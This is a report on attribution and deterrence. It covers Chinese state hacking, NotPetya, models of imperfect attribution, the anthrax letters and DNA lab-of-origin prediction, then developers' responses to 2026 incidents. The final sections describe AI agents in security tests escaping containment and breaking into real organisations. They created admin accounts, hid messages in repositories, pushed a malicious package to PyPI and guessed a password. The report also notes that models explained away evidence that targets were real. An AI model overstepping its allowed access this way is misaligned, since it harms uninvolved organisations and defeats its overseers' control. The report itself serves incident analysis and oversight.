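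The charges, announced on May 19, 2014, were the first against known state actors for hacking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists 31 counts and names five officers of Unit 61398 as defendants and five companies and a labour union as victims. It ties individual officers to specific thefts, alleging for example that one stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while the company was building four nuclear plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm.

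China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues, as Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*. China was never likely to hand over the officers, and none of them has stood trial.

The United States next threatened sanctions, aimed at people with more to lose. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order allowing the government to freeze the property of people and organisations involved in serious cyberattacks. In August, shortly before President Xi was due to visit, Fortune (2015) reported that the administration was considering "unprecedented economic sanctions" on Chinese companies and individuals. Chinese and American officials then held all-night talks, and the administration put the sanctions on hold to avoid overshadowing the visit, according to Fortune.

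On September 25, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), a transcript from the Obama administration, Obama said sanctions were still possible and asked, "are words followed by actions?" The agreement covered only commercial theft, so both countries could keep spying on each other's governments and armed forces.

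### What FireEye counted

FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, tried to find out whether the agreement had worked. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that the company suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. Using its own investigations and the systems it monitored for customers, FireEye identified 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations.

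The legal website Lawfare read FireEye's chart as showing that active compromises fell from 60–70 a month in 2014 to fewer than ten a month from autumn 2015. The decline began in mid-2014, soon after the indictment. The agreement came more than a year later, so it can't have started the decline, but it may have helped keep the numbers low. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought China might have reduced its attacks then to avoid bad publicity.

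The chart starts in February 2013, the month of Mandiant's report, so it can't show whether break-ins were more common before. But the report is unlikely to have had a large, quick effect, because the count was still in the sixties in 2014.

FireEye's monthly chart must count many break-ins in every month they remained active, because five months with 60 new break-ins each would make 300, more than the 262 it found in the whole period. Over 40 months, 262 break-ins is an average of about 6.5 new ones a month. If each lasted ten months, about 65 would be active at any time. If victims began removing intruders after one month, the count would fall by 90%, to about 6.5, even if the number of new attacks stayed the same. Better defence is unlikely to explain the whole decline, but the chart doesn't show how much of it came from restraint by the attackers.

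### Explanations other than the charges

Xi was reorganising China's security forces at the same time. An anti-corruption campaign, already under way in January 2013, targeted officials who used state resources for their own purposes. These could have included hackers who sold their services on the side. In February 2014, three months before the indictment, Xi took charge of a new central body for internet security. Tighter control could have reduced freelance hacking even if the United States had charged nobody.

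The largest reorganisation came too late to have started the decline. China placed its cyber forces under a new Strategic Support Force on December 31, 2015, when FireEye's count was already below ten. But preparations for the change could have disrupted some units earlier.

The attackers may also have become harder to detect. One group developed replacements for one of its favourite tools after a report exposed it in late 2014, and some of the replacements had features to avoid detection. FireEye could count only the break-ins it found, so a group that had become better at hiding would appear to have stopped.

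Other groups may have changed targets. One that had attacked several American organisations through 2014 apparently stopped attacking them, but then broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. It kept using compromised American servers to launch attacks elsewhere. A third group, which attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States, didn't change its tools or infrastructure between mid-2014 and June 2016.

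FireEye found no coordinated change in how the 72 groups operated. If the Chinese government had ordered them all to stop, their behaviour would probably have changed more uniformly, though FireEye doubted that the government controlled them all equally. Thirteen of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. The agreement may have allowed at least some of these attacks, because stolen navigation technology, for example, could have either military or commercial uses.

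Some American officials gave the indictment most of the credit for the decline in attacks. John Carlin, who had overseen the Justice Department's work against economic espionage, pointed to the charges, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. Segal (2016), of the Council on Foreign Relations, warned in *Cyber Week in Review* that FireEye's data did not prove that the agreement was working. FireEye credited a combination of Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure.

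These causes could have reinforced each other, since an embarrassing indictment would have given Xi another reason to bring military hackers under control. The timing is reasonable evidence that the charges contributed, but it's impossible to tell how much from one decline with several possible causes.

### Chinese hacking after 2015

The restraint did not last. In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese men with stealing business secrets for the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service, and American officials accused China of breaking its promise. The officers charged in 2014 had belonged to the army, so some of the hacking may have moved from the army to the ministry.

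In July 2021, the United States and its allies jointly blamed hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security for attacks on Microsoft's email software. The same day, the United States announced charges against four people linked to another group, APT40. The dissertation *Facing the Faceless Adversaries* (Nguyen, 2022) treats the APT40 case as a failure to deter, even though an international coalition supported the accusation.

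Later campaigns were more ambitious. In 2024 American agencies warned that the group Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water and transport operators, apparently so that China could disrupt them in a conflict. Another group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into major telephone companies. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned a Sichuan company over the Salt Typhoon attacks, but in August it and its allies were still warning of similar attacks around the world. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign in September and described the Changsha group in 2026.

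These campaigns show that repeated naming, charges and sanctions did not stop Chinese state hacking in general. They don't show that the 2015 agreement failed to reduce commercial theft, because it did not cover espionage against governments or preparations for war.

### NotPetya

Russia's NotPetya attack shows that even confident attribution can achieve little when the consequences are weak. On June 27, 2017, destructive software hidden in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program spread around the world. It disabled computers at companies including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and the White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion.

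Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. The United States imposed sanctions the next month, but one of the main targets, the military intelligence agency GRU, had been under American sanctions since 2016. In October 2020 the United States charged six GRU officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but they remained in Russia, out of reach.

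The same GRU unit attacked Georgian websites in 2019 and Ukraine's power grid in 2022. It has not launched another attack on NotPetya's scale, so sanctions may have made Russia more careful about software that spreads by itself. However, NotPetya probably spread further than Russia wanted, which would have been a reason for caution even without sanctions. Russia was also fighting Ukraine throughout this period, so only a very large penalty would have made it give up such attacks.

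In 2015, China faced the threat of new sanctions on its companies and could avoid them by making a specific promise. The sanctions and charges against Russia over NotPetya came late by comparison, took away little that Russia still had, and gave it no similar way to avoid them by changing its behaviour.

### Studies of charges, sanctions and public exposure

In a dissertation, Nguyen examined American charges against hackers from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, most of whom the United States had little prospect of trying. Nguyen argues that being branded a criminal deters hackers who want status or thrills, but usually not those who want money. North Korea's Lazarus Group, which steals money for the state, continued after the charges, while the Iranians behind the SamSam attacks stopped immediately.

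The result depends heavily on how Nguyen classifies hackers' motives. SamSam was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It earned its operators millions of dollars, yet Nguyen classifies them as thrill-seekers. If they were after profit, the case would count against the theory. Nguyen also treats Chinese hackers' shift from seeking status to seeking profit as evidence of deterrence, so a case can count as a success for the theory even if attacks continue.

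*Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2025) tested a narrower claim by American officials, that publishing indicators of compromise hurts attackers by forcing them to build new tools and infrastructure. The researchers searched a large set of real network traffic records for indicators from two leading commercial providers, from 150 days before publication to 150 days after.

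Most of the indicators pointed to resources that attackers had abandoned by the time of publication. For one provider, the attackers' activity peaked about 30 days before publication. Whether an indicator was public explained little of the variation in how often it appeared in the traffic. Someone who looked only at activity after publication would have seen that it was low and might have credited the report. The study measures the effect of publishing technical details, not of accusing a government, but earlier activity matters when measuring either effect.

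Evidence on sanctions is mainly expert judgement. A report based on a September 2025 meeting of officials and researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, concluded that sanctions alone do not typically disrupt attacks but can "toxify" an attacker's network, making other people wary of working with it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals*. Chatham House considers the effect of cyber sanctions hard to measure.

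The Carnegie Endowment (2019) noted that indictments rarely led to arrests but might discourage individual hackers from working for certain states. Security experts interviewed for TechTarget's *Nation-state hacker indictments* said that a wave of charges in 2020 and early 2021 had not yet reduced attacks.

A more direct test would compare groups that governments had named with similar groups they had not. Even this would be difficult, because governments tend to name groups that have recently been very active. If a group's activity rises and falls naturally, it will often decline after a peak whether or not anyone names the group.

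### How suspicion of one attacker shelters another

Two works from 2015 treated the attribution of cyberattacks as a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan wrote that governments decide how much certainty they need. Jon Lindsay argued that attribution gets easier as the stakes rise, because ambitious attacks leave more evidence and victims investigate them harder. OpenAI's incidents fit Lindsay's argument. The companies traced the Hugging Face intrusion within days of discovering it, while the less harmful activity on the German wiki and RubyGems went unattributed for months.

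*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender facing several possible attackers. The defender sees evidence that may point to the wrong attacker, appear when nobody has attacked, or be missing after a real attack. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

Punishing the right attacker gives the defender a benefit y, while punishing an innocent one gives it y − 1, which is a loss because y is less than 1. Retaliation therefore pays when

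P(attacker is guilty, given the evidence) > 1 − y

If y is 0.25, for example, the defender retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure. An attacker attacks if its gain outweighs the added risk of punishment.

Suppose there are two possible attackers, A and B, and a piece of malware appears in 60% of B's attacks and 10% of A's. If A and B attack equally often, the probability that an attack with this malware came from B is 60 / (60 + 10), or 86%, so the defender retaliates against B. If A starts attacking four times as often as B, the probability falls to 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%, and the defender does nothing. B can then use the malware without being punished, even though the evidence is as good as before and B has not changed its methods.

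B then has a reason to attack more, which makes A look less suspicious after other attacks. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender can't deter each enemy separately. If it concentrates on its most aggressive enemies and ignores the rest, the others may attack more, which makes the aggressive ones look less suspicious too.

An attacker can also exploit existing suspicion by imitating another attacker. According to American officials, the GRU used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, the best attackers to imitate are those that are already aggressive or usually easy to identify, because evidence against them is the most convincing.

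### When better detection weakens deterrence

Better detection can make matters worse if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. In one of the paper's examples, Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Israel and Saudi Arabia have equally many opportunities to attack, and Israel uses 80% of them while Saudi Arabia uses 50%. Iran fails to detect a third of each country's attacks. All the Israeli attacks it detects produce evidence pointing to Israel, but so do a third of all Saudi attacks. The remaining third of Saudi attacks produce evidence that points clearly to Saudi Arabia.

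When the evidence points to Israel, Iran can be 76% sure that Israel is responsible, which is just enough for retaliation:

(0.8 × 2/3) / (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.76

Now suppose that Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi attacks. At the old attack rates, evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia would be right only 38% of the time, so Iran would stop acting on it. Saudi Arabia would then attack at every opportunity. With more Saudi attacks, evidence pointing to Israel would be right only 62% of the time, and Iran would stop retaliating against Israel as well. Israel would then also attack whenever it could, even though Iran now misses fewer attacks.

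In a second example, North Korea is the only possible attacker, and the United States needs to be 50% sure that an attack took place. At first, its only evidence is a signal that appears after 75% of attacks and 25% of the time when there was no attack. North Korea attacks at 25% of its opportunities. The United States then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and finds it in a quarter of the attacks.

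Finding the code proves that North Korea attacked. But when the United States sees only the older evidence, it considers a false alarm more likely than before and becomes less willing to retaliate, so North Korea's attack rate rises to 33%. A defender that insists on certainty can therefore encourage attackers who expect to leave only ambiguous evidence.

In the model, reducing false alarms always helps, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender can correctly identify who carried them out. Missing an attack is better than detecting it and blaming the wrong party, because the mistaken evidence makes the defender less willing to act on genuine evidence later.

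Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender deters more attacks if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy. It should retaliate more after some kinds of evidence, but not necessarily all, and direct the increase at the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. Having a mild punishment available can weaken deterrence, because the defender may use it when it would otherwise have used a severe one.

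### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer is much easier to punish than an officer of Unit 61398, because a court can fine a company without arresting anyone. The closest parallel in the Chinese case is the US threat of sanctions in 2015, aimed partly at companies that may have had foreign business to lose.

Setting fines in law could commit a government in the way that Baliga and colleagues recommend. The developer would know the penalty before deciding how carefully to test a model, and officials would be less free to settle for a mild response afterwards. The law would also have to specify conduct that the developer can change, as the 2015 agreement did.

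After the Hugging Face, wiki and RubyGems cases, investigators who find a new swarm of agents are likely to suspect OpenAI first. A rival whose agents left similar traces would then have less reason to fear discovery.

The effect of attribution on AI developers would be as hard to measure as the effect of naming Chinese state hackers. If fewer incidents were traced to developers after a large fine, developers might be taking more care, or they might be keeping fewer records or running risky tests on networks where outsiders can't see the results.

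The model doesn't exactly fit careless developers, because it assumes that attackers choose to attack. A developer that doesn't know what its agents are doing can't respond to a deterrent threat until it starts monitoring them.

### What carries over to anonymous misusers

In the model, the defender chooses from a list of possible attackers, but a victim of an anonymous misuser often has no such list, and the misuser can discard an identity that becomes too well known. Van der Horst, Kho and colleagues found in *High Stakes, Low Certainty* that ransomware groups change their names and rent out their ransomware to other criminals, which makes it harder for victims to tell whether a payment would go to a group under sanctions.

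*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that damaging cyberattacks were surprisingly rare before AI was widely used, partly because attackers feared being caught. Investigators identified many attackers by their habits, such as reusing malware or designing attacks in a characteristic way. Extradition treaties let the United States reach some of those living abroad, and governments such as China's and Russia's often restrained their hackers to avoid diplomatic trouble.

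AI could weaken the first of these constraints by making unrelated attackers look alike, as in the Mexican and Brazilian attacks, and in the model a misleading resemblance is worse than no evidence.

Arrest remains a serious threat to people who misuse AI and live in, or travel to, countries that cooperate with the victim's government, so a lone criminal may be easier to deter than the Chinese officers, whose state protected them. But someone who has seen other misusers lose only their accounts has little reason to expect arrest.

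## The anthrax letters and the tracing of engineered DNA

Biological attacks are far rarer than state-backed hacking, and much of what investigators know about tracing them comes from one case. In September and October 2001, someone posted envelopes of anthrax spores to news organisations in New York and Florida and to two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five died. Over the next eight years, the FBI linked the spores to a flask in an army laboratory and then accused the scientist who kept it. The evidence linking the spores to the flask was much stronger than the evidence against the scientist, and no court tested either.

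### From the spores to a flask

The spores belonged to the Ames strain of anthrax, which scientists have found only once in nature, in a cow that died in Texas in 1981. The army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, received that sample and later shared the strain with other laboratories. The attacker therefore almost certainly got the bacteria from a laboratory. But most of the bacteria in the letters were genetically identical to the original strain, so investigators could not use them to identify which laboratory.

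According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), a technician found the first useful clue after growing the spores for an extended period and noticing a few colonies with unusual colours and textures. These colonies came from mutants mixed in with the ordinary bacteria. A culture grown from a single cell usually contains few mutants, while one pooled from many large batches may contain several kinds, so a particular mixture might distinguish one culture from another. No tests for such mutations in anthrax existed in 2001, so the FBI's contractors spent years developing tests for four of them, called A1, A3, D and E.

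Meanwhile, the FBI asked every laboratory known to have the Ames strain for samples of its cultures. Twenty laboratories supplied 1,070 samples, and the contractors screened 1,059 of them. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had requested, reports that 947 gave clear results on all four tests. Of these, 876 had none of the four mutations, 50 had one, 11 had two, 2 had three and 8 had all four.

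Laboratory records linked all eight samples to a flask labelled RMR-1029, which the microbiologist Bruce Ivins kept at Fort Detrick. In 1997 Ivins had filled it with concentrated spores from more than 30 production runs, which probably explains why it contained so many mutants. Investigators made this match in early 2007, more than five years after the attacks.

### How strong was the match?

The Justice Department called the identification of the flask, RMR-1029, conclusive. The National Research Council found the genetic results consistent with the spores in the letters having come from that flask, but wrote that it was "not possible to reach a definitive conclusion" about their origin from the science alone. It also could not estimate the probability of a coincidental match.

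A calculation in the FBI's own statistical report helps to explain why. Among the 947 samples, 27 had A1, 16 had A3, 51 had D and 16 had E. If the mutations occurred independently, the share of samples with all four would be

(27/947) × (16/947) × (51/947) × (16/947) ≈ 0.00000044

At that rate, the FBI should have found about 0.0004 such samples, but it found eight. The mutations were clearly not independent, because laboratories had been giving each other cultures for 20 years and some samples were copies of others.

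The share of samples that matched, 8 out of 947 or 0.8%, depends on how many samples from the flask the laboratories submitted, so it doesn't give the probability of a coincidental match. If they had submitted 72 more from the flask, the share would have risen to about 8%, but an unrelated culture would have been no more likely to contain the four mutations.

Seven of the eight matching samples came from Fort Detrick, but this is less incriminating than it sounds because Fort Detrick had submitted 598 of the 947 samples. It would have supplied at least seven of the eight about 14% of the time by chance.

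The tests also sometimes missed mutations. When the FBI had scientists sample RMR-1029 itself 30 times, they clearly detected all four mutations in only 16 samples. The test for A1 failed to give a clear positive in 13 of the 30. In the main search, the contractors had tested only one sample of each culture, so they could have missed a matching culture from another laboratory.

The same mutations could also have arisen separately somewhere else. In 2007, an FBI team recommended experiments to find out whether the mutations were unique to the flask, but nobody carried them out, according to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*. *Anthrax* (2014), a report by Congress's auditing agency, GAO, still described the limited understanding of how bacteria mutate as a key scientific gap.

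Some evidence points against a coincidence. Tests of 296 samples submitted by one scientist who had studied similar mutants found only D, in three of the samples. Steven Salzberg, whose team worked on the genetics, called the likelihood of a chance match "vanishingly small" in Live Science's *Anthrax in 2001 Letters Was Traced to Maryland by Genetic Mutations*. Paul Keim, whose laboratory tested samples for the FBI, believed the 2011 review had affirmed the strength of the match, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Science in anthrax letter case comes under attack*. RMR-1029 is still the best-supported source, but nobody can say how likely the alternatives are.

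### From the flask to a suspect

Even a certain match would have identified only a flask that many people could reach. The Department of Justice counted 131 people who had been able to enter the secure laboratories in the building where Ivins kept the flask, and 246 who had been able to enter those in another building that had received samples from it. Some people were on both lists. Ivins had also sent spores to outside laboratories.

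The National Research Council concluded that if the spores in the letters derived from the flask RMR-1029, someone had grown new ones from a sample of it rather than using its contents directly. A very small amount would have been enough, and the attacker could have taken it at any time after 1997. The flask's log was little help, because Ivins had failed to record at least 14 withdrawals.

The match helped clear Steven Hatfill, a former Fort Detrick researcher publicly known as a suspect since August 2002. He had worked where the Ames strain was available, had given presentations about anthrax letters and, two days before each mailing, had obtained an antibiotic used against anthrax. But he had never had access to the rooms that held RMR-1029. If the match is right, the circumstantial evidence looked persuasive but pointed to the wrong person.

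The case against Ivins was also circumstantial. Door records showed that he had spent 31 hours in the laboratory on evenings and weekends in September 2001, compared with fewer than nine in the first seven months of the year. He could not give a work-related reason for those hours. Printing defects on the envelopes suggested that they came from a post office in Maryland or Virginia. Investigators ruled out other people by checking their skills, working hours and travel. But PBS reported that searches of Ivins's home and car found no spores, and that the FBI never proved he had posted the letters.

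The Justice Department also accused Ivins of submitting a false sample. In April 2002 he gave the FBI what was supposed to be material from RMR-1029, and it tested negative for all four mutations. The department argued that a properly taken sample could not have missed them all. None of the 30 later samples did, but that doesn't rule out the possibility. If each sample had a 9.5% chance of missing all four, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the 30 would (0.905³⁰).

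A second copy of the April sample was also negative. The National Research Council multiplied 9.5% by 9.5% and estimated that two such failures would happen less than 1% of the time. That assumes the copies failed independently. Both came from the same submission, so the cause of one failure may have affected the other, and the true chance could be higher. ProPublica and its reporting partners also found that Ivins had made available at least three other samples that did contain the mutations, one of them after April, which would be strange if he was trying to hide the match.

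Ivins died by suicide on July 29, 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges. They named him publicly soon afterwards, almost seven years after the first letters, and closed the case in February 2010. The National Research Council did not review the criminal evidence and took no position on Ivins's guilt.

### Predicting a laboratory from its DNA designs

To trace the letters, the FBI had to collect cultures from every laboratory that might have been the source. If someone has deliberately altered an organism's DNA, the alterations may contain clues to who made them. Genetic engineering attribution predicts which laboratory designed a DNA sequence by comparing it with designs from known laboratories. Engineers can often achieve the same result in several ways, for example by choosing different DNA switches to turn on a gene, and they tend to reuse what has worked for them. The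 approach resembles identifying a language model from its answers.

Research has concentrated on plasmids, small, usually circular pieces of DNA that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The repository Addgene stores tens of thousands of them and records which laboratory deposited each one. In *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, Nielsen and Voigt (2018) trained a neural network on 42,364 sequences from 2,230 laboratories.

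*A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) used 81,834 plasmids from 3,751 laboratories. Many laboratories had deposited too few plasmids for a model to learn their habits, so the researchers pooled those with fewer than ten into one category, "Unknown Engineered", which left 1,314 possible answers. Their model used the DNA sequence and six simple characteristics, such as the temperature at which the host organism grows. They didn't split plasmids derived from one another between the training and test sets, so the model couldn't succeed just by recognising a close relative.

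*PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment* (Wang, Kille and colleagues, 2021) matched stretches of DNA directly instead of training a neural network. The largest improvement came from a public competition in which 299 teams submitted entries using Alley and colleagues' data. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reported the results and also averaged the predictions of the four prizewinners.

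| Method | Correct laboratory ranked first (top-1) | Correct laboratory in the first ten (top-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 2018 | 48% | 70% |
| Neural network with organism characteristics, 2020 | 70.1% | 84.7% |
| Sequence alignment, 2021 | 76% | 85% |
| Competition winner | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Four prizewinners combined | 83.1% | 95.1% |

An investigator who accused the winning model's first choice would be wrong almost one time in five. A list of its top ten choices includes the right laboratory about 19 times in 20, but at least nine of the ten are innocent. Such a list is useful for deciding whose records to examine first.

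Longer lists can help investigators rule laboratories out. Crook and colleagues calculated how many names a list needs to include the right laboratory 99% of the time. The winning model needed 299, and the four prizewinners combined needed 177. With the combined model, investigators could set aside about 87% of the 1,314 categories with a 1% chance of discarding the right one. For 95%, the winning model needed 11 names.

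To combine a prediction with other evidence, investigators also need to know how much to trust the model's confidence. After an adjustment, the confidence of Alley and colleagues' model differed from its accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points. For three of the four prizewinners in the competition, the average gap was 23.5 points. The competition rewarded teams only for how they ranked the candidate labs, so they had little reason to make the probabilities accurate.

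### Missing laboratories and borrowed parts

All these results come from tests in which the right answer was one of the options. If half of the plausible culprits were missing from the data, the winning model's top-1 accuracy would fall from 82% to about 41%, and its top-10 accuracy to about 47%. Secret weapons laboratories are especially likely to be missing, because they have no reason to deposit their designs in a public repository.

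The "Unknown Engineered" category does little to solve this problem. It combines 2,438 small laboratories, so even a correct prediction doesn't tell investigators which laboratory was responsible. The best competition teams included the category among their ten guesses far more often than it was the correct answer. This inflated their scores only slightly, as their average top-10 accuracy was 0.7 percentage points lower on named laboratories than on the full data.

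When the laboratory is unknown, a model might still identify the country. For plasmids from outside the United States, Alley and colleagues' simpler model chose the right country out of 33 about 76% of the time. It did worse on countries with few plasmids in the data, and more than half of the deposits came from the United States. A government would need much better evidence to accuse another country of an attack.

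An engineer may also build with DNA that other people designed. Alley and colleagues designed a plasmid that combined DNA from two laboratories. Their model gave "Unknown Engineered" a probability of about 35%, the laboratory behind the plasmid's backbone 3%, and the one behind the added gene 0.3%. When they examined shorter stretches, the model could link parts of the sequence to each laboratory. This is only one example, but it suggests that a match could lead to scientists who designed a useful part and had nothing to do with the finished organism, just as the person who made the material in the flask may not be the person who misused it.

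The laboratories in these datasets were not trying to hide their identity. Lewis, Jordan and colleagues warned in *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (2020) that an attacker could imitate another laboratory's methods to mislead investigators. An attacker could also use an organism that nobody has engineered. The bacteria in the 2001 letters had no engineered DNA, so this method would not have helped to trace them.

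### Would better tracing deter biological attacks?

Lewis and colleagues argue that careless scientists would take more care if they expected investigators to trace an accident to them, and that some attackers would give up. Even an attacker who was confident of not being traced would have to spend effort disguising the DNA's design and accept some risk of discovery.

This argument is reasonable, but the plasmid experiments aren't evidence of deterrence. They measured how often a model could identify a laboratory, not whether that ability changed anyone's behavior.

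The argument is more convincing for accidents than for attacks. A university or company laboratory has funding and a reputation to lose, and its published designs make it easier to identify. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that attribution does little to deter attackers who plan to claim responsibility, or who expect to escape the consequences through disinformation or politics. Someone who is prepared to die in the attack, or to commit suicide before a trial, may not fear punishment either.

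Biological attacks have been too rare to test the argument statistically. If serious attacks happened once every 20 years on average, 37% of 20-year periods would have none, even without deterrence. A long period without attacks after a successful investigation would therefore be only weak evidence that the investigation deterred anyone.

The anthrax letters don't settle the question either. The attacker used a false return address and wrote slogans that suggested Islamist terrorists, which looks like an attempted false flag. The attacker evidently wanted to avoid being identified, but sent the letters anyway. The genetic tests that led to the flask could not have deterred them, because nobody had invented those tests yet.

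### Did doubt about Sverdlovsk protect the Soviet Union?

A secret state programme is harder to deter, because the government that should punish the offenders employs them. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly worked on them.

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology facility. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the following year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outside scientists could not check the Soviet explanation because they had no access to the city. In the 1980s Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, considered it plausible.

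In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged that the military was responsible, and Meselson led a team that investigated in the city. The team found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone stretching south from the facility, and that animals had died of anthrax farther along the same line. The zone matched the wind direction on a day shortly before the outbreak. Meselson and colleagues published these findings in 1994 and concluded that spores had escaped from the facility.

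Doubt about the cause helped the Soviet Union deny the accident for 13 years, and its weapons programme grew during the 1980s. But better tracing might not have exposed that programme. The convention allows work on dangerous microbes for defence, so proof that the spores came from the facility would not by itself have proved that the Soviet Union was making weapons.

Stronger evidence of the programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described it. The British and American governments, which also wanted Mikhail Gorbachev's cooperation on ending the Cold War, confronted Soviet leaders in private, but the programme continued. Yeltsin ordered an end to it in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, but American officials later doubted that Russia had fully complied.

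Weak attribution therefore made it easier for the Soviet Union to keep violating the treaty, but it probably wasn't the main reason the programme survived. The programme began years before the outbreak and continued after two rival governments knew about it. Those governments had other priorities, and the Soviet Union could veto any action by the UN Security Council, which hears complaints under the treaty.

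## How developers and lawmakers responded when harm was traced

After the Hugging Face intrusion was traced to OpenAI in July 2026, the company shut down a family of models, blocked the test behind the attack and expanded its monitoring. By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Exposure clearly prompted some of these companies' responses, but OpenAI would have had to make other changes even if nobody outside the company had found out.

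### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI took its first emergency steps in the early hours of July 20, when it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. The same day, it blocked ExploitGym from running, cut most of the research environment's access to outside networks and removed the package server through which the agents had escaped. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

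OpenAI made longer-term changes in August. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It also extended its monitoring of chains of thought, which had concentrated on internal coding work, to the training and testing of its frontier models. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate knowing what the attack looked like. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company expected tighter security to slow its research while it fixed the flaws.

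Changes to disclosure came later. On September 5, the day after outside researchers published their findings about the German wiki, OpenAI promised its framework for reporting misalignment. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it has since announced agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. This only partly answers a criticism from David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Discussing the earlier METR and Redwood investigation with Nolan, he argued that groups whose access depends on a company's goodwill have a reason to avoid displeasing it.

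### Which companies searched and which were told

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three intrusions by the next day. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on July 27, though at first it could reach only two of them, neither of which had noticed an intrusion. It published its findings on July 30.

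All three intrusions happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company that several AI developers use. The tests were supposed to be sealed off, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real.

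In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion that it had missed in its first search. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, and found no others as serious.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude believed it was in a simulation. It corrected that account in September, concluding that its models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. So a company can identify the right model within a day and still misjudge why it caused the harm.

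Meta and Google revealed much less. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates Meta's confirmation to August 5. Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) says the confirmation followed a report in The Information. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and promised a full retrospective once it had the facts, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) called Meta's statement brief and vague.

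Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of this at the end of July but did not think it had to tell the public. The company confirmed the intrusions in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) explains that Gemini found login details for two of the companies in public software repositories and guessed a password at the third. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, said the company had not disclosed the intrusions because "the model acted appropriately". Gemini reportedly took no information, apparently because it detected that it was in the wrong systems.

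| Case | When it happened | How the company learned | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, German wiki | May to July | Employees apparently knew by June 21 | Outside researchers, September 4 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Own alert on July 19, then a match with the victim's evidence | OpenAI, July 21 |
| Anthropic, first three | April onwards | Own search, July 23–24 | Anthropic, July 30 |
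| Meta | Date not given | Irregular says it told Meta in late July | News report, then confirmation on August 5 |
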